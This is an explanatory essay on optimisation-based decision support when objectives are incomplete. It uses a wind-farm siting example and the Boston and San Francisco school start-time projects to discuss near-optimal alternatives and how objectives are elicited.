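# Designing decision-support algorithms for choices whose objectives are incomplete

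## Why the best plan in a model can be the wrong plan

A decision-support algorithm is a computer program that gives people a recommendation, ranking or score to use in making a decision. Some optimise, which means they search possible school timetables, power systems or marine reserves for the one that scores best on something measurable, very often cost. Others make predictions, such as how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, for a judge to consider before deciding.

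A decision-support program usually accounts for only part of what people care about. An objective is a quantity that a model minimises or maximises, and an incomplete objective leaves out something that matters to the people deciding or to those affected. An unmodelled factor is anything that bears on the choice but isn't in the model. Typical examples are whether the neighbours will accept a building site and whether a council will vote for the plan.

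Operations researchers, who use mathematics in planning, met this problem when they applied their methods in government. A 1976 paper, *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, attributed the poor reception of optimisation there to fuzzy constraints and vague, multiple objectives. One response is to have the optimiser find several plans that score nearly as well as the best one but differ from one another, and let people choose among them.

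### A county with three sites

Suppose a county needs 100 megawatts (MW) of wind power and has three possible sites, A, B and C. The planner must decide how many megawatts to build at each. These three numbers are the decision variables, the quantities the model can set, and a plan assigns a value to each. A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint, or required condition. Here the constraints are that the total must be 100 MW and no site can hold more than 60 MW.

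A megawatt costs 10 units at A, 10.5 at B and 11 at C. If cost is the only objective, the best plan is easy to find by hand. Filling the cheapest site and putting the rest at the next cheapest gives 60 MW at A and 40 MW at B, for 1,020 units.

The county may be willing to pay a little more than the minimum. Slack is how much worse than the optimum a plan can score and still be considered. *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (Dubois and Ernst, 2021) defines the near-optimal plans as all feasible plans x whose cost f(x) satisfies f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)M, where M is the lowest possible cost and ε is the slack. With a slack of 5 per cent, the county would consider any feasible plan that costs up to 1,071 units.

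Now the county adds a second objective, land. A megawatt takes 2.0 hectares at A, 2.1 at B and 1.95 at C. With two objectives there is usually no single best plan, but some plans can still be ruled out. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every modelled objective and better on at least one. The feasible plans that no other plan dominates make up the Pareto front. The table gives the six extreme plans, and every other feasible plan is a blend of these six.

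| Plan (MW) | Cost | Above the minimum | Land (ha) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 40 | 1,020 | 0% | 204 | Pareto front |
| A 60, C 40 | 1,040 | 2.0% | 198 | Pareto front |
| A 40, C 60 | 1,060 | 3.9% | 197 | Pareto front |
| A 40, B 60 | 1,030 | 1.0% | 206 | dominated |
| B 60, C 40 | 1,070 | 4.9% | 204 | dominated |
| B 40, C 60 | 1,080 | 5.9% | 201 | dominated |

Every plan on the front builds at least 40 MW at A. Site A costs less and uses less land per megawatt than site B, so while A has room, moving one megawatt from B to A saves half a unit of money and a tenth of a hectare. A plan on the front therefore either fills A to its limit or doesn't use B at all. Without B, site C can supply at most 60 MW, so A has to supply at least the other 40.

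The plan with 60 MW at B and 40 MW at C is dominated because it uses as much land as the cheapest plan and costs 50 units more. The standard practice with two objectives is to show only the Pareto front, and an analyst who does this will not show the county this plan.

Suppose that the residents near A would block construction, and that the model leaves this out. The cheapest plan now delivers only 40 MW, because only the turbines at B get built. No plan on the front delivers more than 60 MW. The cheapest plan that delivers all 100 MW is B 60, C 40. B 40, C 60 would also deliver 100 MW and use 3 fewer hectares, but it costs 10 units more, which puts it outside the 5 per cent slack. The plan to choose is therefore one that the two-objective analysis had discarded.

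The county could have set A to zero in the model, and the optimiser would then have returned B 60, C 40. But that requires someone to know about the residents' opposition while the model is still being built. The opposition may also be only a guess about how angry people will be in two years' time, which is harder to express as a constraint than a known fact.

An older example has the same structure. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. By trial and error he arrived at wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Two years later George Dantzig and a colleague, Laderman, found the optimum with linear programming, a method for problems in which every formula is a weighted sum. Their solution replaced the evaporated milk with beef liver. Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling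 to Generate Alternatives*, point out that the method itself makes the diet monotonous. The standard procedure returns a corner of the feasible region, and a corner of this problem can contain no more foods than there are nutritional requirements, which is nine.

Institutions such as schools and prisons plan menus with models of this kind, and the harm from a boring menu can go beyond boredom. Willis and Petraglia note that people who dislike the food throw it away. These people then miss the nutrients too. A factor left out of the model thus causes the plan to violate constraints that the model included, just as the residents near A leave the county short of its 100 MW.

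### Brill's argument

The general argument dates from E. Downey Brill's *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). Brill, a civil engineer, objected to what he saw as an optimistic habit of using models to obtain "the answer". He criticized both least-cost models and the multi-objective models that followed them. If a model leaves out some considerations, he argued, the best plan may lie in the inferior region, his term for the dominated plans.

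Dominance is relative to a list of objectives. If plan X dominates plan Y on cost and land, Y is no better on either, but it may still be the better plan if it is enough better on a consideration the list omits. Adding a third objective helps only if it happens to track that missing consideration. Suppose the county adds the length of new power cable, and A also lies nearest to the grid. The plan with B 60 and C 40 is still dominated by the same plan as before. If the county instead adds "megawatts built at A" as an objective to minimise, the plan joins the front, but only someone who already knew about the residents would think of adding it. Dubois and Ernst likewise criticise multi-objective methods in general for assuming that the analyst knows which objectives are at stake and can put them into the model.

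Brill's second reason for distrusting a single answer was the possible shape of indifference curves, which join outcomes that a person likes equally well. Textbooks draw these curves smooth. If real preferences make them wavy, there can be many local optima, which are plans that no small change improves. Finding one of them doesn't rule out a better plan elsewhere.

Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, reported further practical difficulties from their work on wastewater systems. Computing the whole front can become impractical with many more than two objectives, and many of the plans along it hardly differ from their neighbours. They thought that at least one objective is usually missing anyway, so planners should search outside the front as well.

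A plan on the front can also be a poor one. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a machine-learning case in which a model with large errors can stay undominated merely because it is very small, although no user would accept it. The county has a mild version of this problem. A 40, C 60 is on the front because it saves one hectare compared with A 60, C 40, but it loses 20 units.

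*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) uses a small geometric example to show how much an analyst could miss by insisting on the optimum. The feasible plans fill a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100), and the model maximises the first coordinate. The second coordinate stands for an unmodelled concern, where higher is also better. Every point on the right-hand edge scores 100, so the solver picks one arbitrarily, even though the second coordinate runs from 1 to 100 along that edge. If the corner at (100, 100) moves to (99, 100), the only optimum is (100, 1), the worst point in the triangle for the second concern. Giving up 1 per cent of the score would allow the plan at (99, 100), which raises the second coordinate from 1 to 100.

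They designed the triangle to produce this result, so the factor of a hundred is not a real-world estimate. The instability is more serious, because a 1 per cent change in the input data moved the optimum from possibly excellent to certainly terrible. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), on the switching of power lines, similarly observes that many plans can differ in score by much less than the uncertainty in the problem's definition.

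Evidence from the year of Brill's paper points the other way. Planners in DuPage County, Illinois, prepared a land-use plan with a model that handled several objectives at once. According to *Development of a Comprehensive Land Use Plan*, 31 of the 32 municipalities accepted it and asked for revisions on only 0.5 per cent of the acreage. Their acceptance is good evidence that the model left out nothing that would have made them reject the plan, though it doesn't show whether they would have preferred a dominated one. Brill claimed that the best plan may lie in the dominated region, but the DuPage case suggests that a well-made list of objectives is sometimes good enough.

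Most dominated plans really are worse. The plan with A 40 and B 60 costs 1 per cent more than the cheapest plan, takes more land and still needs site A. Yet the model doesn't show that it is worse than the plan with B 60 and C 40. If anything, it looks better, because its cost is closer to the minimum. Someone with knowledge from outside the model has to tell the two apart.

Brill therefore wanted optimisation models to generate alternatives, help people evaluate and elaborate them, and prompt ideas. In the county, the program would present 60 MW at B and 40 MW at C alongside the cheapest plan. If the board leans towards this alternative, the analyst can use the same model to test it. If C turns out to hold only 30 MW, for example, the county is 10 MW short without A. A board member who sees this shortfall may ask whether the residents near A would tolerate a few turbines in return for a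 share of the income, an option that no one had put into the model.

Several algorithms now search for such plans, under the name modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), but they have a weakness of their own. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, observe that near-optimal plans usually differ along whatever technical dimensions the modeller picked, so they match the interests of stakeholders (the people affected by a decision, or able to help or block it) only incidentally. The slack also matters. At 4 per cent, the county's limit would be about 1,061 units, and the search would again miss the plan the county needs. Bergup and colleagues propose interviewing stakeholders about their objectives before generating any plans, which helps with some kinds of omission more than others.

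### Where the gaps come from

Some considerations are hard to measure. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* gives political favour as an example, and the look of a landscape would be another. A model can also leave out things that engineers understand well, such as the power lost in transmission lines. Viens and colleagues solve a standard simplified model of a three-node electricity network that omits these losses, and the solver puts all the generation at one plant. In a fuller model of alternating current, which includes the losses, that plan doesn't work. The county could narrow gaps like these by surveying the residents near A or paying for a better model of the grid.

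Effort helps much less where people disagree. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that a society with plural values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. They called public policy problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as solving an equation, where everyone can tell whether the problem has been solved. In the county example, land is easy to measure, but a farmer at B and a birdwatcher at C will not agree on what a hectare is worth, and others in the county may think the objections at A deserve no weight. A modeller can assign a weight to each of these and run the program, but this settles the dispute in favour of whoever chose the weights.

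Rittel and Webber went further, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems without severe qualifications. The county needs a fairly modest qualification, though. A 60, B 40 is optimal for cost, given those constraints. Problems arise when someone calls the plan optimal without mentioning the objective and constraints.

The remaining gaps are things that nobody thinks of until they see a concrete plan. Rittel and Webber gave a reason to expect these: the information a planner needs depends on the solutions the planner has in mind, so a complete description of the problem would require a list of every conceivable solution in advance. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made. The students then ticked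 the relevant objectives on a master list of 28 and marked which of these they had already written down. The 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had written down only 6.0 of those unaided. About 71 per cent had missed at least one of the objectives they went on to rank among their top five.

More time didn't help much. In another of the studies, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through. On average, they still came up with only 6.8 of the objectives they later ticked and missed 7.9. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for their own.

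A long list probably leads people to tick some objectives too readily. The researchers included a bogus objective in the importance ratings, and it scored only 2.9. This suggests that the students weren't rating everything highly, but it doesn't quite show that they ticked carefully. A different bias worked in the opposite direction, since the students matched their own wording to the master list rather liberally and so got credit for objectives they had arguably missed. A larger limitation is that the experiments covered only personal choices and used a checklist as the prompt. They show that people recognise far more objectives than they recall, but it is an inference that a set of wind farm plans would remind a county board of missing objectives in the same way. The inference is plausible, and planners had reported something similar long before. In *Generating Alternative Solutions for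 Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981) listed among the familiar reasons for combining human and computer effort that people's understanding of a problem changes as they consider possible solutions.

In practice the three kinds of gap overlap, and a decision maker's silence can look like any of them. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, a 1982 paper on land-use planning that shares its main title with Willis and Petraglia's, allows for issues that decision makers have not revealed. For example, a commissioner may know that the residents near A will sue but prefer not to tell a consultant.

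### Complementing judgement and replacing it

An algorithm replaces judgement when its output is the decision, as it would be if the county built whatever plan the program returned. People would still use judgement to choose the objective, the site limits and the cost figures, but they would have no chance to use it after that. This is fine for a tame problem, such as solving an equation, where nobody needs a choice of answers.

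To complement people's judgement, the program has to do what they do less well, which is to check feasibility and keep the cost of a departure within a known limit. It also has to leave room for what Hopkins, Brill and Wong called implicit knowledge, which people hold but no one can incorporate in the model. They argued that people can use this knowledge only when they see alternatives that differ in ways it bears on. The county's first two plans on the front, (A 60, B 40) and (A 60, C 40), differ only in where they put 40 MW. To a board member who knows about the residents, they are the same plan because both put 60 MW at A, so she needs to see a plan without A.

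A right of veto is therefore a weak form of complementing, because a board with one plan in front of it can only say yes or no, and the analyst learns little from a no about what to change. Willis and Petraglia wrote sarcastically that colleagues had "considerately" spared decision makers the distraction of seeing any other solutions. They described MGA as a tool for the decision maker, who makes the final choice from a small, manageable set of plans by weighing the objectives that the model doesn't quantify.

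The person may still choose badly. If the residents near A were bluffing, the county has accepted a plan that is 50 units worse to avoid a fight it would have won. A board can just as easily reject a good plan out of habit or because a few people shouted. Complementarity, in which a person and an algorithm together decide better than either does alone, is a claim about outcomes that researchers have to test by experiment.

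## Two school timetables, in Boston and San Francisco

Boston's public schools ran into the same problem as the invented county with its wind farms. In December 2017 the district withdrew a new school timetable about two weeks after a unanimous vote for the policy behind it. The timetable met the district's own goals far better than the one it would have replaced. Three years later two of the researchers who had worked on it, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, helped San Francisco change its school start times. This time they gave officials thousands of timetables to explore, and the district adopted one.

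### Buses and start times

A Boston school bus carries pupils for one school at a time. After dropping them at a school that starts at 7:30, it can collect pupils for another that starts at 8:30, and perhaps for a third at 9:30. If all three schools started at 8:30, they would need three buses. Districts therefore stagger their start times, and Boston had used 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 since 1990.

How much this saves depends on geography, because the bus has to get from the first school to the first stop of its next trip in time. The cost of changing one school's start time also depends on when the others start. Boston's staff planned routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools, so they had no practical way to estimate what a different timetable would cost.

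The district launched a national competition for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the winning algorithm. It assigns pupils to stops within walking distance of home and links the stops into trips for each school. For every school it keeps several sets of trips, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, since a bus on a short trip is free sooner for the next school. It then picks one set per school, considering all schools together, to minimize the number of buses across the city. Finally, it works out each bus's itinerary.

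In the team's experiments, keeping two sets of routes per school and choosing between them for the whole system improved the result by 20 per cent over using each school's own best set. The best routes for one school can be a poor fit for the city, much as the cheapest wind farm plan was for the county.

The algorithm's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes. To keep the transition smooth, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. This part of the project worked, and it did not change school start times.

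### The timetable that Boston withdrew

Changing the start times as well could have cut the fleet to 450 buses, but the district wanted more than savings. From 2016 it consulted the public about what a timetable should achieve, which produced four goals. As many high-school students as possible should start after 8:00 a.m., because early starts cut into teenagers' sleep. As few elementary pupils as possible should finish after 4:00 p.m. Schools with many special-education pupils should get priority, and money saved on buses should go into classrooms. The district also wanted to achieve all four goals equitably.

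The model gives each school S a start time t(S) and minimises

Σ a(S, t(S)) + Σ b(S, t(S), S′, t(S′)).

The first sum runs over schools, and a is the penalty for giving a school a particular start time. For a high school, a is large at 7:30. The second sum runs over pairs of schools, and b is a penalty that depends on both their times. For transport, b is high when buses from one school would struggle to go on and serve the other. It can also cover safety, for example by penalizing timetables that let two large neighbouring high schools out at the same moment. Each goal has its own penalties, and the model adds them up, weighted by the policymakers' priorities.

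There are too many possible timetables to check them all, so the algorithm starts from one, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for those while holding the rest fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. Bertsimas and colleagues used this method to explore tens of thousands of trade-offs between the goals, and the district chose the one it labelled "optimal". Under that timetable, the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 fell from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 fell from 33 to 15 per cent. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the further saving at $12 million a year.

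The School Committee voted unanimously on 6 December. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) describes this as approval of new start times. Bertsimas and colleagues say the committee approved a policy that all future timetables should optimise the agreed criteria. The difference matters because a member can vote for later high-school starts in general without taking anything from a particular school, whereas the timetable named the schools affected.

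Parents packed committee meetings, and community groups and city councillors complained too. On 22 December the district withdrew the plan. It would have changed the start times of 85 per cent of the 125 schools, and the median change was an hour.

### What the model left out

All four goals describe the new timetable without comparing it with the old one. A plan that moved a school by ten minutes would score the same as one that moved it by two hours, if both put the school at the same time of day. The objective therefore included no penalty for large changes.

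The size of the change matters because families have arranged their lives around the old times. Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* notes that family work routines often follow the school day, and that Boston's plan moved elementary schools earlier to make room for later high schools. If an elementary school starts and lets out an hour earlier, a parent whose shift ends at a fixed time has to find another hour of childcare or a different shift. In *Breaking the Early Bell*, Dou, Gihleb and colleagues (2026) found suggestive signs that after California moved to later start times, parents arrived at work later and were more likely to still be there after 4 p.m.

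Part of this would have been easy to add, by making the penalty a(S, t) grow with the distance between t and the school's current start time. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the families' concerns can go into the model as further objectives. But someone would still have had to choose how much weight to give the penalty, and a heavy weight would have protected the early high-school starts that the plan was meant to end. A penalty per school also doesn't distinguish between a family that can adjust easily and one at the same school that can't. The district knows where its pupils live, but it would have had to ask about their parents' work shifts.

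Boston did ask families which start times they wanted. Families and staff tended to favour times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a school. At Boston Renaissance, which started at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents named that time as their favourite, but no other time would have pleased everyone either. The model could trade off the survey's satisfaction score against the number of buses, but each extra point could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. So the district had considered preferences and found them too expensive to satisfy. A favourite time is also a poor measure of hardship, because a parent may mildly prefer 8:30 to 8:00 but be unable to manage 7:30.

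### Whether the protest was right

The protests alone do not show that the new timetable was bad. The old one had serious faults. The 1990 policy required schools to rotate through the three start times every five years, which would have shared out the bad slots, but the district never enforced it and most schools kept their original times. Economically disadvantaged high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

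Bertsimas and colleagues also report that elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than the high-school figure, because a later start isn't clearly an advantage for a young child and the district treated late finishes as harmful.

The people who complained were not representative of the people affected. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* attributes the opposition to "some school communities" that stood to lose. A parent whose child's school moves to a 7:30 start has an obvious reason to attend a meeting, while a teenager who would have slept longer may not know what she has lost. The survey was also unrepresentative, because schools with more disadvantaged pupils returned fewer responses. Withdrawing the plan left the old inequities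 and the early high-school starts in place.

Bertsimas and colleagues concluded that an algorithm lets a city's leaders decide by an agreed standard and resist the "political whims of special interest groups". This assumes that the goals were sound and the politics failed. Alternatively, the goals were incomplete and the protest revealed what they lacked. Both explanations are probably partly true, but nobody followed the families through a year of the new timetable to find out. Either way, the model left out opposition strong enough to stop the plan, and that opposition reduced the $12 million saving to zero.

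The two readings have different implications for future timetables. If the objective was incomplete, officials should look for timetables that cause less upheaval. If the protesters were mainly defending an advantage, such a search could give them a veto. Officials can use a tool to find acceptable plans, but they still have to decide whose acceptance should count.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

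In December 2020 the chief of operations of San Francisco's public schools contacted Delarue. A 2019 state law required that, by autumn 2022, the district's middle schools start no earlier than 8:00 and its high schools no earlier than 8:30. The district's schools used as many as 18 different start times. Delarue and Martin took on the project with Zhen Lian. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes the result as the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States.

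In an interview with UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches, Delarue said that the team had switched from looking for the best timetable to looking for ones that were good enough, meaning that they wouldn't wreck the bus budget. A much simpler estimate of transport costs was enough for that, and it cut the time to produce an optimised timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds.

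With 133 schools and three possible start times, there are 3^133 timetables, a number with 64 digits. The algorithm narrowed these to a few thousand good ones, though LA School Report puts the figure at about 1,000. The researchers made these available through a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick the constraints they cared about and see the best timetables that met them. For example, an official could tick a box to have a group of schools all finish early, see how it would affect the cost of busing, and try something else if the change was unaffordable.

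The earlier Boston paper gives some idea of how many extra buses a rougher transport model might require. In a simulated district, spreading bus routes evenly over three start times needed 151 buses, while optimising which school got which time needed 136. Letting the middle group of schools start at any five-minute mark saved only two more. Ignoring geography would therefore add far more buses than limiting schools to three standard times.

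San Francisco had its new timetable by April 2021 and introduced it that August, with schools starting at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Under state law, 7:50 is too early for middle and high schools, so only schools for younger children could legally start then. The timetable also aligned the finishing times of many nearby elementary schools so that their teachers could train together, a benefit that none of Boston's four goals covered. The researchers estimated that the timetable saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses.

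### Two teams that wait for each other

Delarue and colleagues explain their approach with a simple mathematical model of two teams: policymakers, who know the objectives and constraints but can't solve the optimisation problem, and researchers, who can solve it but don't know the policy. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Lian called this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The policymakers can't say exactly what they want until they have seen what is possible, and the researchers can't show them until they know what to optimise.

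Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers need two days to turn the officials' comments into a new timetable, and the officials need two days to study it and comment again. Each team waits while the other works, so a round takes four days. If the researchers worked twice as fast, a round would take three days, and even if they produced timetables instantly, it would still take two. But if the officials could generate timetables themselves, they would no longer have to wait, and a round would take two days without either team working faster.

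The researchers therefore conclude that reducing the teams' dependence on each other matters more than making either team more productive. In practice, they say, investing in better interactive tools is more important than investing in faster algorithms. Boston's algorithm took half an hour, so a faster one would hardly shorten a round that lasts four days.

Speed still matters, because it decides whether an interactive tool is usable. Few officials would tick a box and wait 30 minutes to find out whether it was a good idea. In an eight-hour day they could try 16 ideas at 30 minutes each, or 960 at 30 seconds each. According to the paper's abstract, the interactive approach relies on the fast algorithm. So the advice seems right for a team whose algorithm is already fast enough to use interactively. A team whose algorithm takes 30 minutes should probably make it faster first, even if that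 makes it less precise, as happened in San Francisco.

The model also assumes that both teams share a goal. That fits a transport office and its consultants, but not Boston's families, who disagreed with one another about when school should start.

### What families thought a year later

In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff at its elementary and K-8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) schools. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes a survey of nearly 28,000 people in which a majority approved of the changes. The paper's abstract gives the number as approximately 27,000. A Georgia Tech student poster, Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), reports 6,304 responses, of which 531 left the satisfaction question blank. The larger figures therefore probably refer to the people invited,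 which would make the response rate a little under a quarter.

The average answer was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), slightly above neutral. Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population by ethnicity, language, special-education status and school, and none of these corrections moved the average by more than 0.04. But reweighting can't correct for people who answered because they were unusually pleased or annoyed.

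| Respondents | Average satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 3.26 |
| Got their first-choice start time | 4.09 |
| Got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Got their third choice | 1.84 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |

The largest differences are between people who got the time they wanted and people who didn't. This suggests that respondents were mostly judging their own school's slot, and may have cared little whether officials chose it with a spreadsheet or by drawing lots.

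The factor missing from Boston's goals appears here too. Average satisfaction fell by about 0.031 points for each minute that a school's start time moved later. If that rate holds over half an hour, a start 30 minutes later would lower average satisfaction by nearly one point.

Two groups averaged below neutral in satisfaction, and African American parents were less satisfied than others even when they got their first choice. A timetable can be acceptable on average and still dissatisfy the groups a district worries about most.

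*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, by the editors of the issue that carried the paper, credits the project with "improving stakeholder satisfaction". The survey measured satisfaction only once, after the change, so it can't show an improvement. It also left out families with children only in high school, although later high school starts were the main reason for the law.

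### How much credit the tool deserves

The researchers delivered an answer in Boston and failed, then delivered a tool in San Francisco and succeeded. This difference may not fully explain the outcomes, because the cities also differed in several other ways.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a timetable | 30 minutes | tens of seconds |
| Law requiring later starts | none | state law, with a deadline of autumn 2022 |
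| Schools at the time of the decision | open | mostly online |
| Previous start times | three, largely fixed since 1990 | up to 18 |
| Outcome | withdrawn after about two weeks | in effect from August 2021 |

The law may well be the most important of these. Boston's protesters could demand that everything stay as it was, and they succeeded. In San Francisco, the old timetable would soon have been illegal for some schools, so opponents had to argue for a different change. But the district acted a year before the deadline, which the law alone doesn't explain.

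School closures made that early start easier. Delarue called them "an opportunity to start with a clean slate". According to The Nation (2024), San Francisco sent its pupils home in March 2020, brought the youngest back part-time in April 2021, and kept most middle and high schools closed until August 2021. The new times took effect when schools reopened. Many families had no current school run to disrupt and had to rebuild their routines anyway.

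It is also unclear how many families used the tool. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) say in *Let's Have a Conversation* that Boston's attempt failed because stakeholders felt excluded, and they list parents and principals among those who used San Francisco's tools. Other accounts, including the paper's abstract, mention only policymakers. If exclusion was the problem in Boston, a spreadsheet for officials would help families only indirectly, by letting officials act on objections they already knew about. Boston had run a consultation and a survey, so its families had a say in the goals, but they had much less say in the choice among timetables.

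San Francisco's timetable has at least lasted. The school district's list, *School Start and End Times for 2025-26*, still shows starts at 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. That is good evidence that the district found a workable plan, but it also can't return to the old one, because the law that ruled it out is still in force.

Drossman and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of the back-and-forth alone. They reduced the San Francisco problem to 10 schools and three start times, which leaves 59,049 possible timetables. Language models played the stakeholders, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables, and talked to another language model that could run an optimiser. The simulated stakeholders got their best possible timetable 17 per cent of the time when they tried to explain everything in a single message, and 65 per cent of the time when they had a full conversation.

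That difference is not due to law, the pandemic or the city, so it supports the idea that people get better plans when they can react to proposals. But the evidence covers one stakeholder at a time, each with fixed preferences that the software could in principle satisfy completely. San Francisco's officials, by contrast, had to choose one timetable for 133 schools, knowing that some families would get their third choice.

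## Deciding what to put in the model and what to leave to people

Boston asked the public what a school timetable should achieve before it set its four goals, but the goals still left out how far each school's start time would move. Consultation is a sensible start, but people's answers will have gaps. The analyst also has to decide which considerations belong in the model, which are more useful as a figure printed next to each plan, and which should be left to the people choosing the plan.

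### Getting a fuller list

The business students who listed their objectives unaided thought of fewer than half of the ones they later ticked. They ranked the objectives straight away, so they may have favoured their own ideas. To reduce this bias, Bond and colleagues had 70 executive students pick their ten most important objectives from the master list and rank them about a week later. In this group, 35 per cent had not thought of their top-ranked objective on their own, compared with 10 per cent in the earlier group.

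Executives planning for their own company did no better. In 1995 Keeney, one of the researchers, began interviewing 12 leaders of Seagate Software, a company that a disc-drive maker was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and society. Afterwards each executive received a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, each had named 14 of the 39, or 36 per cent. A group can endorse a list without every member caring about every item, so the gap probably overstates how much each person forgot. But the executives had forgotten different things, which is a good reason to interview people separately and pool the results.

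In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had just missed some of their own objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly and 36 per cent said they had thought too little. In the experiments that followed, two prompts worked best. One gave people the names of categories of objectives, which in the county might be money, nature, neighbours and electricity supply. The other warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to add more. Both prompts produced more objectives without lowering their quality. Showing a few sample objectives, or giving the challenge without the warning, helped less.

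In an hour, an interviewer can take a person's unaided list of objectives, go through the categories, say that most people miss about half of theirs, and then show a master list pooled from earlier interviews. The 2008 experiments offer no direct evidence that a longer list leads to a better decision.

Keeney recommends first asking what people want to achieve, an approach he calls value-focused thinking. People usually start by asking which of the available options is best, and those options may be too few. Keeney also recommends separating fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they lead to something else. Quade (1981), in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, gives the example of an official who asks where to build a medical centre. If the official really wants better health in the district, neighbourhood clinics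 or screening programmes might achieve more, but a model that only chooses sites will never return them.

The distinction also prevents double counting. If the county's cost figure already includes power cable, "shorter cables" is a means to lower cost, and adding it as a separate objective would count the same money twice.

Some objectives will still surface only when people see a plan they dislike, so the first list can't be final. Quade, writing for a handbook of systems analysis, preferred to start with a vague statement of objectives rather than a precise one. If a client commits to precise objectives too early, the analyst must either work with objectives that are probably wrong or argue about them at the end.

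### Four places for a consideration

A consideration on the list can become an objective, a constraint, a figure the analyst reports for each plan but does not optimise, or a matter left to the people choosing. Four tests, applied in order, determine which it becomes.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the analyst measure or predict it for every plan? | go on | leave it to people |
| Is it a true limit, which no gain elsewhere could justify breaking? | constraint | go on |
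| If the program pushed the measure as far as it would go, would people still get what they wanted? | go on | report it |
| Do the people with a say roughly agree on its weight? | objective | report it |

**Measurement.** The residents' reaction at site A fails this test because it is a guess about people's mood in two years. Replacing it with something easy to count is tempting but can mislead. Quade warns against judging schools by spending per pupil, which measures input, or refuse collection by tonnes collected, which measures the crews' workload. Neither shows whether the children learn or the streets are clean.

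A requirement should be a constraint only if it is a true limit. People can trade one objective for another, but a constraint is absolute, so a careless one can waste a lot of money. Quade cites a weapons study in which a limit on casualties led to plans that spent $100 million to save one more life, when the same money could have saved many more lives elsewhere. Analysts can check each constraint by loosening it slightly, running the model again and showing people the saving. If the saving makes them waver, the constraint should be an objective instead. For example, the county's total of 100 MW is a constraint only if 95 MW wouldn't do.

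Hospitals served by blood banks in the New York area wanted blood to be available whenever they needed it. Treating this as an absolute requirement would have meant keeping huge stocks, much of which would have expired. The analysts instead allowed hospitals to postpone elective operations when supplies ran short. In the first test of the new system, the share of blood that expired fell from 20 to 4 per cent, and weekly deliveries per hospital fell from 7.8 to 4.2.

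A measure that is harmless to report can distort decisions when it becomes an objective. For example, a town that wants safer roads could count the speeding drivers it catches. To maximise that number, it would hide its patrol cars, because visible patrols deter speeding and so produce fewer fines. Minimising average travel time from fire stations carries much less of this risk, since fire engines that arrive sooner protect lives and property.

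**Agreed weight.** Land fails this test because the farmer at B and the birdwatcher at C disagree about what a hectare is worth, so the county should report it separately. Quade quotes a complaint that analysts who combine such measures into a single score bury political judgements in their procedures, where officials seldom see them. *Guidance for Decision* (Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues, 1980) describes an alternative called satisficing, in which people agree on a minimum acceptable level for each objective and accept any plan that meets them all. The farmer and the birdwatcher might both accept 204 hectares. But if people set their minimums too high, no plan will pass.

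### How much a ranking depends on the weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing plans on several objectives at once. In its simplest form, the weighted sum, each plan a gets a total

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a),

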